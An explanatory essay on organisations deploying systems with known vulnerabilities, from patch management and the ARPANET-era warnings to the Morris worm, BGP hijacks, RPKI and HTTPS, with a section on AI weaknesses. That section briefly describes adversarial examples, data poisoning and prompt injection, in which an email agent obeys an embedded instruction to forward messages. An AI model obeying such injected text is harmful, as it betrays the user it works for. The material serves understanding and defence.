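# Deploying AI systems with known security vulnerabilities: when organisations adopt, and what computing history shows

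## What it means to deploy a system with a known vulnerability

A vulnerability is a weakness in a computer system that an attacker could use. It is known once somebody has described it publicly or reported it to the organisation that runs the system. Organisations regularly deploy systems with known vulnerabilities, and they keep older systems running after learning of their flaws. They have done this since the first computer networks, and they now do it with AI products, which have some weaknesses that nobody knows how to remove.

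Do organisations wait for a security problem to be solved before adopting a technology? What does the history of computing show about those that waited and those that did not? How should an organisation manage the risk in a high-stakes setting, where a successful attack could kill people, disrupt critical services, harm national security or lose very large sums of money? Answering any of these questions requires defining some terms first, because the word "vulnerable" covers situations that have little in common.

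### The basic terms

A dental practice might run a booking program on a computer in its office. Patients log in from home to change their appointments. By mistake, the program doesn't check whose record a patient is asking for, so a patient who alters the request can read a stranger's file. The missing check is a vulnerability. A working method of using it, such as a script that collects every file in turn, is an exploit. When the company that sells the program learns of the mistake, it sends out a new version with a patch, a change that removes the vulnerability by adding the check.

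The patch does not make the practice safe, because the receptionist may use one password everywhere and the program probably has other mistakes that nobody has found. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all the chosen protections are in place.

Suppose the new version does not work with the practice's X-ray software. The owner could switch off online booking, or leave the old version running until the X-ray supplier supports the new one. If she leaves it running and records what the flaw is, why she is tolerating it and until when, she has made a risk acceptance, which is a recorded decision by a named person to operate a system despite its residual risk. Without that record, the practice runs the same risk, but nobody has decided to accept it.

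An organisation that uses software accepts its risk by default, as Souppaya and Scarfone (2022) point out in *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They list three other responses. The organisation can mitigate the risk by patching the software or isolating the vulnerable machine, transfer part of it (for instance, to an insurer), or avoid it by uninstalling the software.

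The official definitions are wider than the dental example suggests. NIST's glossary entry for *vulnerability* includes weaknesses in procedures and internal controls as well as in code, and its entry for *residual risk* likewise covers whatever risk remains after security measures. The CERT Coordination Center, a US body that handles reports of flaws, uses an even broader definition. Its *Vulnerability* page defines the term as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a security policy, even an unstated one. The causes it lists include design decisions and unexpected interactions between systems, so a program can be vulnerable even if every line does what its author intended.

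### Which flaws to tolerate, for which use, and for how long

Nearly all software ships with flaws. The main public list of them, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), numbers each reported flaw and held about 260,000 entries in December 2024 (Mell and Spring, 2025, *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*). It has grown much faster since. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to people searching code with AI tools. Many of those flaws had presumably been in working products for years before anyone looked for them.

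Attackers use only a small share of the flaws on the CVE list. VulnCheck puts the share at about 1.4%, and Cornelißen reports that it has stayed steady as the list has grown. A study that Mell and Spring cite found 5%. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) catalogues flaws that attackers have definitely used. In December 2024 the catalogue had 1,228 entries, or 0.5% of all CVEs. That share is low partly because the catalogue covers only products that matter to the US government or to critical infrastructure. These figures measure different things, and all of them miss exploitation that nobody observed.

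Even if attackers exploit a steady share of disclosed vulnerabilities, the number they exploit grows as disclosures grow. Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. According to the group's figures, reported by Greig (2026) in *Google*, monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited 141 distinct vulnerabilities in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate was about two-thirds higher than the year before.

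Defenders cannot keep up by fixing everything. Mell and Spring say companies fix 16% of vulnerabilities a month. If a firm closed 16% of its open flaws every month, half of the flaws open today would remain after four months and about an eighth after a year. The firm could safely leave those open if it always fixed the ones attackers were going to use, but nobody can yet predict those with much accuracy.

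Patching is slow because staff have to test a patch against the firm's other software, and some fixes need manual work. Souppaya and Scarfone explain that installing a patch quickly gives attackers less time but raises the chance that an untested change breaks something, while testing first does the reverse. They add that managers lean towards delay because they tend to see an outage caused by patching as self-inflicted and one caused by an attack as somebody else's doing. They think this view is misleading, since an organisation can largely choose when a patching outage happens but not when an attack does.

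A rule against running anything with a known flaw would therefore stop most organisations from working. They can, however, decide which flaws to tolerate, for which use, and for how long. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, argues that severity scores alone are a poor guide, and that organisations should also consider whether attackers are exploiting a flaw, how exposed the machine is, and what the business would lose. The missing check in the booking program matters a great deal on a server that anyone can reach from the internet, but hardly at all on a laptop with no network connection. The risk from a flaw in an AI system also depends on where the system is used. Lohn (2020), in *Hacking AI*, an introduction for policymakers, contrasts film recommendation systems, which attackers have little reason to target, with national security systems, which face many well-funded adversaries.

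### Whether a fix exists

Much of the responsibility for an attack through a known vulnerability turns on whether anyone had a remedy at the time.

Often a fix exists and the organisation has not applied it. For example, the maker of the booking program released the patch in May, but in September the practice is still running the April version. Souppaya and Scarfone explain that people postpone routine patches because they are not urgent and installing them interrupts work. They add that each postponement makes the next emergency worse, because a new patch may depend on earlier ones that staff skipped.

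Elsewhere a fix exists but is slow or costly to spread. In heavily regulated sectors, a manufacturer may have to test and certify an update before customers can install it, and customers who go ahead alone may lose their warranty. Some machines have to run for long periods without a break. Others depend on software that its maker no longer supports, so the only real remedy is to replace the machine. The hardest case is adding security to a technology already in wide use, where many separate owners may each have to change their equipment. It makes little sense to blame one owner for the overall pace, but it is fair to ask what that owner did in the meantime. Souppaya and Scarfone advise organisations to isolate equipment they cannot patch and to review periodically whether it is still worth the cost and the risk.

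Finally, there are weaknesses that nobody knows how to fix. A patch ordinarily follows the announcement of a flaw by days, weeks or months, but when no fix is known, the wait has no end date. The organisation can limit what a successful attack would reach, or it can do without the system. Official procedures are poorly suited to such weaknesses. US federal agencies usually have two weeks to deal with a new entry in CISA's catalogue, but the catalogue leaves out weaknesses with no remedy, however often attackers use them. Mell and Spring note that a flaw qualifies only if a patch, a workaround or some other remedy is available.

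The classification of a vulnerability needs a date because it can change. A flaw may have no known fix at first, then have one that takes years to spread, and eventually persist only because a careless organisation has not applied it.

### How a learning system is built and attacked

Ordinary software follows rules that programmers wrote, while a learning system also gets its behaviour from training on data. At its centre is a model, a mathematical function with anywhere from a few to hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers gather examples, such as labelled photographs, and run a training program that adjusts the parameters until the model's answers fit the examples. They then build the model, often with its parameters frozen, into a larger system that feeds it new inputs and acts on its outputs. Nobody chooses which patterns the model picks up, and Lohn explains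 that training captures whatever is in the data, including human biases. A language model is a learning system that is trained on very large amounts of text and responds to text with more text. An agent is a language model that is connected to tools, such as a web browser or an email account, and can act with little supervision.

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a learning system gets it wrong. Lohn made one from a photograph of Healy Hall, a building at Georgetown University. A common image recogniser classed the original as a castle with 85.8% confidence, but after changes that a person would struggle to see, it chose triceratops with 99.9% confidence. The attack took no more than 20 lines of code and ran in about a second. Having an exact copy of the model made the attack easier. An attacker without one can often still cause some error, because pictures altered to fool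 one recogniser tend to fool others, but forcing a particular wrong answer is harder.

Data poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker tampers with the training data so that the system learns what the attacker wants. The attacker doesn't need to break into anything. In one of Lohn's examples, an attacker targets an antivirus program that learns from the files it encounters. The attacker first circulates harmless code that resembles the planned malware, and the program may learn to treat both as safe. Large models are exposed because of where their data comes from. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's standard vocabulary for these attacks, note that usually no single organisation controls all the data used to train such a model. The datasets are often lists of links to files on other people's servers.

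A trained model can leak private data. Models tend to be more confident about examples they saw in training, so an attacker who submits a patient's details to a diagnostic model and checks its confidence may learn that the patient's record was in the training data. Models that generate text or images can reproduce pieces of their training data when given certain inputs. In both cases, the attacker may only need to be able to query the model.

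Prompt injection occurs when a language model follows text in the material it reads as an instruction. For example, a model that manages an inbox may read an email telling it to forward other messages to a stranger, and do so. The victim is usually the person the model is working for. The damage can be greater with an agent, because the attacker gains the use of its tools. Vassilev and colleagues attribute the weakness to instructions and data reaching the model through the same channel, and they found no defence that gives full protection.

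### Why retraining differs from patching

Repairing the booking program meant adding one check in one place. A programmer could find the gap, see why it was wrong, and confirm afterwards that altered requests fail. A model that mistakes a university building for a dinosaur has no faulty line to correct, because its answer comes from a great many parameters acting together. Vassilev and colleagues warn that organisations may be unable to audit a model's parameters for weaknesses as they often can with source code.

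Developers can retrain the model on altered pictures with the correct labels. That makes similar attacks less likely to succeed, but it may not protect against other kinds. Lohn describes defences that work against an attacker who limits the average change per pixel but fail against one who limits the largest change to any pixel. Lohn also judged, in 2020, that retraining a model costs more than finding a new way to attack it. Optimising a model to resist attack can also make it less accurate on ordinary inputs. In conventional software, a bad patch can break a program, but adding a missing check doesn't inherently make the program worse at its normal tasks.

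It is also hard to know when a vulnerability has been fixed. Designers of modern encryption can often prove that it is secure under stated conditions, but nobody has an equivalent proof for the learning methods in wide use. Developers therefore adopt defences because they seem to work, and researchers have repeatedly broken them. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that as long as a language model has any probability of some unwanted behaviour, there are prompts that will trigger it. Retraining that makes the behaviour rarer without eliminating it therefore still leaves prompts that an attacker could find.

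Some weaknesses in AI systems can be reduced or fixed. A technique called differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on what a model can reveal about any one person in its training data, though it usually makes the model perform worse. Researchers have also made progress on provable defences against data poisoning, but not yet for the largest models. The software around a model is ordinary software, so if the email program that an agent uses is missing a check, its maker can patch it. One AI product can therefore contain a flaw that its operator has neglected to fix and another that nobody can fix, and each needs to be judged separately.

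Lohn compares weaknesses in models to flaws in computer hardware, which are hard to repair once the equipment is in use, and looks to the rest of the system for protection. Researchers have shown that stickers on a stop sign can make a car's vision model read it as a 45 mph speed limit. The car may still stop if its lasers detect crossing traffic, or if its designers have programmed it never to cross a blind junction at speed. Such system-level defences limit the harm when a component is fooled, but they leave the vision model as easy to fool as before.

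## 1967 to 1988: warnings before the ARPANET, and the first large worm

The ARPANET, the research network that grew into the internet, carried its first messages in 1969. It belonged to the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the US Defense Department agency that funds speculative technology. By then, engineers had been describing for more than two years how strangers could abuse computers that people use remotely.

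### What engineers knew in 1967

In the 1950s an organisation could protect a computer by locking the room. That was no longer enough in the 1960s, when time-sharing let many people use a computer at once, some of them from terminals in other buildings, connected by telephone line. In *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems* (1967), the engineer Willis Ware examined how each part of such a system could leak information. An outsider could tap the lines or pick up radio emissions from the processor. An operator could load a doctored version of the controlling software. A maintenance engineer could rewire the machine so that its protections only seemed to work, and a skilled user could quietly alter the software from a terminal. Ware also doubted that reusable passwords gave enough protection, though some universities thought they did.

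He expected networks to spread across borders, and wondered whether a foreign government might make a professional effort to defeat the protections of a private network. He also warned designers of civilian systems not to count on users' good behaviour, because users from many companies answer to no common authority. He thought owners of private data would pay only for protection against the threat as they saw it.

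At the same conference, Petersen and Turn (1967) proposed passwords that work only once and regular checks on hardware, software and staff in *System Implications of Information Privacy*. They thought engineers could build systems in which the cost of protection was proportional to how much protection the owner wanted, though they had no solution for hardware breakdowns.

Ware's 1967 paper lists things that could go wrong with shared computers in general. It never mentions the ARPANET, though it has since become known as a warning about that network. Ware took it for granted that attackers would come, but he declined to judge how serious any one weakness was and did not say how likely the dangers were.

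### The 1970 report

In June 1967 a Defense Department official asked ARPA to set up a task force on protecting classified information in shared computers. The job went to Robert Taylor, whose office was also planning the ARPANET, and Ware chaired the task force. Its report, the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), is usually called the Ware report.

The task force compared closed and open environments. In a closed environment, every user has a security clearance and works at a guarded terminal over protected lines. An open environment also has users without clearance, who connect over ordinary lines. The task force concluded that engineers could already build an acceptably secure system for a closed environment, but not for an open one. It advised against putting classified information in an open system unless the owner could accept a significant risk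 of accidental disclosure.

The reasons it gave would still apply to most software today. Operating systems were too large to test under every condition that might arise, and the worst software risk was probably a loophole that the designers had not foreseen. Nobody could quantify the overall risk of a leak or reliably estimate the cost of security, but security would certainly cost least if designers considered it before building the hardware and software.

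The task force, which made the first official attempt to set out the principles of computer security, nevertheless wanted the military to start using shared computers. Security directives at the time prohibited this, and the task force called for changing them immediately because designers needed operating experience to learn how to make such systems secure. It attached conditions, including interim standards and certification by people who had not built the system.

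Few people outside government could read this advice. The task force wanted industry to see the report, and acknowledged that everything in it could be found in a good technical library. But the Pentagon classified it as Confidential, partly because readers might take it for official policy. Ware (2000), in *Security Controls for Computer Systems*, recalled that it stayed classified for nine years, until RAND, the research institute where he worked, republished it in 1979. He credited the report with launching computer security within the Defense Department.

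### Breaking into a carefully designed system

James Anderson, a member of Ware's technical panel, led a follow-up for the US Air Force, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972). He and his colleagues assumed a malicious user who had a legitimate account and could write programs. They judged that existing commercial systems could not withstand such a user, and that security had to be designed in from the start.

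The study proposed the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to reach data. It must be tamper-proof, impossible for programs to bypass, and small enough to test completely. The study also described a flaw that later became notorious, in which an operating system copies a user's data without checking where the data will end up. The user can then overwrite part of the operating system and take control of the machine.

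Multics was the best available test of careful design. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and its industrial partners built this time-sharing system partly with ARPA money, and its designers took protection seriously from the beginning. *A brief description of privacy measures in the Multics operating system* (1967) called protecting systems that people did not yet fully understand "a large and intricate problem". The Air Force was considering Multics for a Pentagon computer centre that would hold both Secret and Top Secret material, and two of its officers, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, tried to break in.

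*Multics Security Evaluation* (1974) reported flaws in the hardware, software and operating procedures of Multics that could be exploited without great effort. It also showed how an attacker could leave a trap door, a hidden way back in, that the system's managers would be unlikely to find. Yet it rated the design significantly better than that of other systems of the time. It advised against using Multics where some users had no clearance, but considered it acceptable where everyone was cleared to at least Secret.

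Their recommendation shows that people who had just broken into a system could still support its use, as long as its owner restricted who could reach it. Bill Ricker later worked with a member of the team that attacked Multics. In *Security issues are not discussed in this memo* (2026), he recalled that once engineers had repaired the flaws, the National Security Agency (NSA) accepted a carefully configured Multics machine as the link between an unclassified military network and the open one.

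### The Wright brothers story

In the first chapter of *Dark Territory*, his history of cyberwar (reproduced on Barnes & Noble's page for the book), the journalist Fred Kaplan tells a popular anecdote about why the ARPANET went ahead without security. Stephen Lukasik, ARPA's deputy director, showed Ware's 1967 paper to Lawrence Roberts, the network's chief scientist. Roberts begged him not to impose a security requirement, saying it would be like telling the Wright brothers that their first aeroplane had to fly fifty miles with twenty passengers. Roberts wanted to take things step by step, and thought the Russians would need decades to build anything similar.

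The evidence for this is thin. Kaplan told Knowledge at Wharton that he heard the story from a former head of ARPA while researching the book, more than forty years after the event. In that interview, he attributed the reply to the team working on the ARPANET and did not mention Roberts. He attributed it to the team again in The Long + Short's *Going dark* (2016).

Some of the details are wrong. Kaplan described Ware's paper as a secret memo in one interview and as classified in the other, but Ware presented it at a public conference. The book places that conference in New York, while RAND's record of the paper lists Atlantic City.

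The date is also uncertain, and the conversation could have taken place years after Ware's talk. Lukasik (2019), in *Unpublished Autobiographical Essay of Steve Lukasik on His Accomplishments at ARPA*, wrote that he joined the agency in 1966 to work on detecting nuclear tests and ran the agency from 1970 to 1974. He discussed his part in the network at some length but mentioned neither Ware's paper nor the reply.

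Roberts served on both the steering group and the technical panel of Ware's task force. That is better evidence of what he knew than the anecdote, which also makes him sound as if he had barely considered the subject. A conversation of this kind probably did take place, since other designers have given similar reasons, but the anecdote is not a reliable source for Roberts's exact words.

### Why the designers went ahead

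The comparison with the Wright brothers is reasonable, whoever made it. Alex McKenzie worked at BBN, the company that built the ARPANET's switching computers. He said in Xconomy's *What ARPANET's History Can Teach Us About Cybersecurity* (2019) that he and his colleagues were building a prototype, mostly among friendly people, and expected the builders of a later network to learn from their mistakes. Nobody involved imagined a worldwide commercial system.

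The project might easily have been cancelled. According to Lukasik, who was drawing on a later history, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had lost confidence in ARPA by early 1967, and his deputy favoured closing the agency. In that position, ARPA needed to get the network working more than it needed to secure it.

Protection would also have been expensive. The first switching computers had about 24 kilobytes of memory, and encryption equipment was largely reserved for government. Paul Baran, an engineer at RAND, had earlier designed a network that would encrypt everything from sender to recipient, as the newsletter Keyed In recounts, but the ARPANET did not follow his plan directly. So the designers had a more secure plan available, but nobody had shown that ARPA could have afforded to build it.

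In January 1972, computer scientists at a seminar in Colorado debated a cheaper measure, which was to have messages carry credentials showing who had sent them. Xconomy reports that Peter Denning wanted to know who was trying to log in to his computers, but the proposal failed.

In December 1973 the network engineer Robert Metcalfe warned ARPANET users about intrusions in a short memo, RFC 602. He wrote that in recent weeks people had crashed at least two major computers under suspicious circumstances, and that two high-school students in Los Angeles had obtained the master password of a third. Metcalfe gave three causes: users chose passwords that were easy to guess, such as their initials; anyone who found the right telephone number could dial in without identifying themselves; and many people still enjoyed breaking into systems. He suspected that serious intrusions were more common than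 anyone knew.

The designers' case is therefore strong for 1969 but weaker for later years, when the experiment became a service. Lukasik was proud of having taken the network from researchers who, in his view, would have studied it forever, and given it to people who would use it. ARPA handed its operation to a military communications agency in 1975. That would have been a natural time to ask which protections a network in daily use needed.

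A better opportunity came on 1 January 1983, when the ARPANET's computers switched to the protocols that the internet still uses. David Clark of MIT, one of the architects, listed the goals behind them in *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols* (1988). The main goal was to connect existing networks. Below it, in order of importance, were these:

1. keep communicating when networks or the machines between them fail
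2. support several types of service
3. work with many kinds of network
4. let different organisations manage their own parts
5. be cost-effective
6. make it easy to attach a new computer
7. account for the use of resources

Security is not on the list. The closest item is accounting for use, which comes last. Clark explained that the order reflected the network's military purpose, and that a commercial network would have ranked accounting much higher. Despite the military purpose, the architects left out protection against hostile users because they expected to keep such people out. Clark told the Washington Post, in an interview quoted in Bibliobytes' *Internet of Crime?* (2015), that they had thought about security and knew that untrustworthy people existed, but "we thought we could exclude them."

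In the same series of articles, which CTVotersCount's *Net of Insecurity* quotes, the engineer David Crocker called it silly to think anyone could have solved these problems thirty or forty years earlier, when nobody could solve them even in 2015. He was right about the harder ones, since the 1970 task force had said that an open system was beyond the technology of its time. But requiring better passwords or asking callers to identify themselves needed no scientific advance.

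In 1983 the Defense Department restricted who could reach its operational computers by moving them off the ARPANET and onto a separate military network. According to CFR Education's *Cyberspace and Cybersecurity*, the department cited the sensitivity of military systems and the growing skill of hackers. The move partly adopted the distinction between closed and open environments that the task force's report had drawn thirteen years earlier.

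The separation did not keep spies out. In 1986 the astronomer Clifford Stoll began tracking intruders who turned out to be West Germans selling what they found to the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, so the Soviet Union had not needed to build its own ARPANET first. Ricker remembers that the intruders passed through MITRE, the research organisation where he worked, using computers with dial-up modems. MITRE's security specialists had repeatedly asked its IT staff to protect those machines but got no response. One Monday they found that the IT staff had introduced new measures over the weekend without explanation, and they learned the reason only when Stoll published his book.

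### The Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next without anyone's help. Eugene Spafford of Purdue University analysed it within weeks and described how it worked in *The Internet Worm Program* (1988).

The worm looked for other machines that its current host communicated with, then tried several ways into each. One was a debugging feature in a widely used mail program, which let a sender run commands on the receiving machine. Another was a service that reported who was logged in. This service copied requests into a fixed amount of memory without checking their length, so an overlong request could overwrite neighbouring memory and take over the program. The worm also guessed passwords, trying variations on each user's name and then a list of common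 words. When it found a password, it tried it on the same user's accounts on other machines. It also moved between machines that administrators had set up to accept each other's users without a password.

After breaking into a machine, the worm sent over a small program that fetched the rest of it, then began spreading from there. It damaged no files. Each new copy checked whether the machine already had one, and normally one of the two would shut down. Morris apparently worried that administrators would defeat the worm by faking the presence of a copy, so he made one copy in seven keep running regardless. That decision caused the harm, because copies built up on reinfected machines until the machines could do nothing else.

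Most of the weaknesses were already known. Metcalfe had complained about guessable passwords fifteen years earlier. In 1979 Morris's father, also called Robert Morris, and Ken Thompson reported in *Password Security* that they could easily find 86% of a sample of 3,289 passwords. Machines were deliberately set up to accept each other's users, for convenience. The mail program's debugging feature was also deliberate, and manufacturers and administrators had often left it switched on. Only the flaw in the login service seems to have been generally unknown, and even that was an example of a mistake that Anderson had described in 1972 and that programmers would keep making for decades.

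No one counted the machines the worm infected, and the usual figure of about 6,000, a tenth of the internet, is an estimate. The programmer Paul Graham, a friend of Morris, wrote in *The Submarine* (2005) that he was present when someone guessed that the internet had about 60,000 computers and that the worm might have infected 10% of them. The US General Accounting Office, in *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), traced the 10% to an estimate for MIT alone. The worm could infect only two types of computer, so the proportion of vulnerable machines differed at other sites. The report also cited a Harvard researcher who had asked users over the network and put the total between 1,000 and 3,000. That would be 2% to 5% of the guessed 60,000, so the true figure may have been half the usual one or less.

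By the next morning, programmers at the University of California, Berkeley, were sending out a fix for the mail program. Some sites had disconnected from the network to stop the worm, so they couldn't receive the emails explaining how to remove it. Nobody had the job of coordinating a response, so people who happened to know each other did it by telephone and email.

Later that month DARPA, as ARPA was by then called, had Carnegie Mellon University set up the CERT Coordination Center (Denny 2026, *Security issues are not discussed in this memo*). It was the first computer emergency response team, and its job was to tell others how to respond to attacks. In 1990 a federal court convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 and sentenced him to three years' probation, community service and a fine of $10,050.

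The engineers who set the internet's standards also changed their procedures, though more slowly. Steve Crocker, who took charge of a new security area in their standards organisation, recalls suggesting that every standard be required to include a section on security. Brian Carpenter, then at the physics laboratory CERN, dates this to about October 1989. In the exchange, which Denny reproduces, Carpenter adds that such sections became normal around then, but that most were very weak for many years.

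## 1988 to 2026: the commercial internet ships first and is repaired slowly

In April 1989, five months after the Morris worm, Steven Bellovin of AT&T Bell Laboratories published *Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite*. It described flaws in the internet's protocols, the rules that all its computers follow to exchange data. The worm had relied on weak passwords, careless settings and a programming mistake, but even a perfectly written program would have the flaws Bellovin described if it followed the rules. The web did not exist yet and hardly anyone had the internet at home, so the warning came well before mass adoption.

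Bellovin reprinted the paper with a commentary fifteen years later, as *A Look Back at “Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite”*, and recalled that accidents had first made him worry. Somebody at Bell Labs once plugged a new workstation into the wrong cable, and it gave itself the address of the gateway, the machine that passes traffic to other networks. Bellovin reasoned that anything that could happen by accident could also be done deliberately. He also thought protocol flaws were much harder to fix than bugs, because a repaired computer still has to communicate with unrepaired ones.

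One flaw discussed in the paper was in how computers open a connection. The computer being contacted replies with a starting number, which the other computer must repeat as evidence that it received the reply. Berkeley's version of the Unix operating system raised this number in fixed steps, so an attacker could predict it, pose as a machine that the target trusted, and send commands without seeing a reply. Robert Tappan Morris had described the method in 1985, three years before he released his worm.

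Few people took notice until Kevin Mitnick used the method against the computers of Tsutomu Shimomura, a security researcher. On 23 January 1995, the day a newspaper reported the threat, Metzger (1995) told a security mailing list, in *I would suggest*, to read Bellovin's paper, which was almost six years old. Bellovin later published a fix that used cryptography to make the numbers unpredictable. It spread less widely than he wanted, partly because the extra calculation mattered on very busy web servers.

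### How a network can claim someone else's addresses

The paper also warned about routing, which is how traffic is directed across the internet. The internet is made up of roughly 80,000 independent networks, which engineers call autonomous systems (ASes) and identify by number. Each network uses the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can deliver traffic to. The neighbours add their own numbers to the announcement and pass it on, so it lists the networks it has crossed.

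If a router has two routes to an address, it picks the one for the smaller block of addresses. If the blocks are the same size, it generally picks the shorter path. BGP itself does not check that the network at the start of the path holds the addresses. A network can therefore attract other people's traffic by announcing their addresses, and will usually get it if it announces them in smaller blocks than the holder does.

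On the morning of 25 April 1997, a router in AS 7007 mistakenly announced false routes for much of the internet. It had received about 23,000 routes from a customer, a smaller internet provider. Bono (1997) admitted in *7007 Explanation and Apology* that his company had not filtered the routes the customer sent. For reasons he could not explain, the router split them into smaller blocks and removed the record of where they had come from, so they seemed to originate in AS 7007. By the last count, there were more than 73,000 of these routes.

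Bono's staff cut the router's link to Sprint, a much larger provider, after 15 minutes. Half an hour later they unplugged everything. Sprint's network kept spreading the false routes, and its technicians could not clear them. Bellovin wrote that the world's routing tables took more than four hours to settle after the router lost power.

The 2008 incident began when the Pakistani government ordered internet providers to block YouTube. Bellovin explained on the day of the incident, in *A Pakistani ISP "Hijacks" Youtube* (2008), that Pakistan Telecom had set up its own machines with YouTube's addresses instead of taking the obvious approach of adding those addresses to a blocklist. Its announcement of the addresses reached PCCW Global, a larger provider, which passed it on to the rest of the world.

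*YouTube Hijacking*, by RIPE NCC, the registry that hands out internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East, reconstructed the sequence. YouTube normally announced a block of 1,024 addresses. At 18:47 UTC on 24 February, Pakistan Telecom announced 256 of them, and within two minutes the false route had spread to its full extent. YouTube took 80 minutes to announce the same 256 addresses, which recovered only part of the traffic because neither announcement was now more specific than the other. Eleven minutes later it announced them as two blocks of 128. These took precedence over the false route wherever they arrived, but they reached far fewer networks. The hijack ended at 21:01, when PCCW withdrew the route.

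Better filters at the two providers would have contained both incidents. Filtering works well for a small customer with a short list of addresses, but Bellovin noted that it is hard between large networks, which carry routes for thousands of others. Checking a neighbour's identity does not solve the problem either, because the neighbour may be passing on false routes it received. In 2004 he still called routing security a research problem and wrote that nobody had implemented any of the proposed solutions.

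### Signed route origins

Work on the present remedy, the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), began in 2006. *An Infrastructure to Support Secure Internet Routing* (Lepinski and Kent, 2012) sets out the design, which follows the way organisations already obtain addresses. Five regional registries receive large blocks and pass parts of them to national registries, internet providers and other holders. Whoever hands over addresses also issues a digital certificate for them. The certificate doesn't identify the holder, so the registries avoid the cost and legal liability of checking identities.

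A holder can then sign a Route Origin Authorization (ROA), a record that names a network allowed to announce a block. It can also set the smallest size into which that network may divide the block. Mohapatra, Scudder and colleagues (2013), in *BGP Prefix Origin Validation*, specified how a router compares announcements with these records:

- A route is valid if a record covers the block, names the network at the start of the path and permits a block of that size.
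- It is invalid if at least one record covers the block but none of them matches the announcement.
- It is "not found" if no record covers the block.

If YouTube had signed a record in 2008 that let only its own network announce the 1,024 addresses, and only as a single block, Pakistan Telecom's route would have been invalid. Any network that rejected invalid routes would have ignored it. But those networks would also have ignored YouTube's emergency announcements, which were for smaller blocks. An address holder therefore has to anticipate, when it writes the record, whether it will need to announce smaller blocks.

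The protection is also incomplete by design. Mohapatra and colleagues acknowledged that a determined attacker can make a forged path pass as valid by putting the rightful network's number at the start of it. They said the system protects against misconfiguration more than it provides "true" security. It would have caught the AS 7007 routes, which had lost their real origins, but it cannot catch a leak that leaves the origin intact.

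Registries began issuing certificates in 2011. IPinfo's *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes* (2026) reports that 70.3% of announced blocks were valid in September 2026, up from 54.0% a year earlier. The share was 65.0% when blocks were weighted by the number of older-style (IPv4) addresses they contained. *A first look at common RPKI publication practices* (2025) measured coverage at almost 60% of blocks in December 2025. Thirty-seven years after Bellovin's paper, about 30% of blocks still had no valid record, and a record helps only where other networks check it.

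### Encrypting the web

HTTP, the protocol browsers use to fetch pages, sends everything as readable text. Whoever runs a network along the way, such as a café's Wi-Fi or an internet provider, can read or change the pages. HTTPS sends the same messages through an encrypted channel. It stops those networks from reading or altering the traffic, and lets the browser check that it has reached the right site (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017, *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*). For this check, the site presents a certificate in which an organisation the browser trusts confirms that a particular encryption key belongs to the site's name.

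HTTPS also limits the harm from a false route, since a network that diverts traffic cannot normally pose as the intended site. It does not protect users from a dishonest or badly coded site, and an eavesdropper may still learn which site somebody is visiting.

Netscape introduced HTTPS in the mid-1990s for online payments. For most of the next two decades, sites used it mainly for payments and logins. Site owners had to buy a certificate, install it by hand and renew it, and encryption added to the server's load. A secure page also could not load scripts from insecure sources, so a news site might have to wait for its advertising suppliers to switch first. Owners worried that they would lose speed, search ranking and advertising income. Justia (2017), in notes from a Google conference, reported that CNET had the same worries, but that all three improved after it switched to HTTPS.

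The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, attributed the change to news about surveillance, more powerful servers, Let's Encrypt, and pressure from industry, governments and browser makers. EFF helped to found Let's Encrypt, which has issued free certificates automatically since the end of 2015. It had issued about 28 million by the start of 2017 and passed 100 million that June (EFF, 2017). Many site owners did not have to ask for a certificate because, according to EFF, hosting companies such as WordPress.com, Shopify and Squarespace had made HTTPS the default for the sites they ran (Price, 2016).

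Browser makers meanwhile discouraged the use of HTTP. In early 2017 Chrome and Firefox began warning users about to type passwords or card numbers into HTTP pages, and in July 2018 Chrome started labelling every HTTP page "Not secure".

The share of Firefox page loads that used HTTPS rose from 37.8% in October 2015 to 52.9% in February 2017, according to BetaNews' *HTTPS now protects half of all web traffic* (2017). EFF put it at 66% by the end of 2017. Google's *Say "yes" to HTTPS* gave 64% for Chrome on Android phones that year, up from 42% a year earlier, and over 75% for Chrome on Macs. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chrome's figures rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020, then levelled off. Much of the early growth came before the warnings, so they cannot have caused it. Too many things changed at once for these figures to show how much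 each contributed.

The percentages also depend on what people count. Felt and colleagues imagine two users who read the same nine insecure pages from one secure search page. Secure pages make up 10% of page loads for the user who opens each result in a new tab, but 50% for the one who returns to the search page with the back button each time. Counting page loads also gives popular sites more weight. In February 2017, more than half of desktop browsing was secure, but half of the top websites still used HTTP by default, and most servers for less popular sites did not support HTTPS at all.

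Thompson and colleagues found that most of the remaining insecure traffic goes to private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router. Many homes use the same private address, so no authority can certify who owns it. On public sites, HTTPS accounts for 97% to 99% of visits. Thompson and colleagues argue that the remaining insecure visits still matter, because an attacker needs only one to redirect somebody. In October 2026, Chrome began asking all users for permission before making an insecure connection (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026, *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*). An earlier trial suggested that the typical user would see less than one warning a week.

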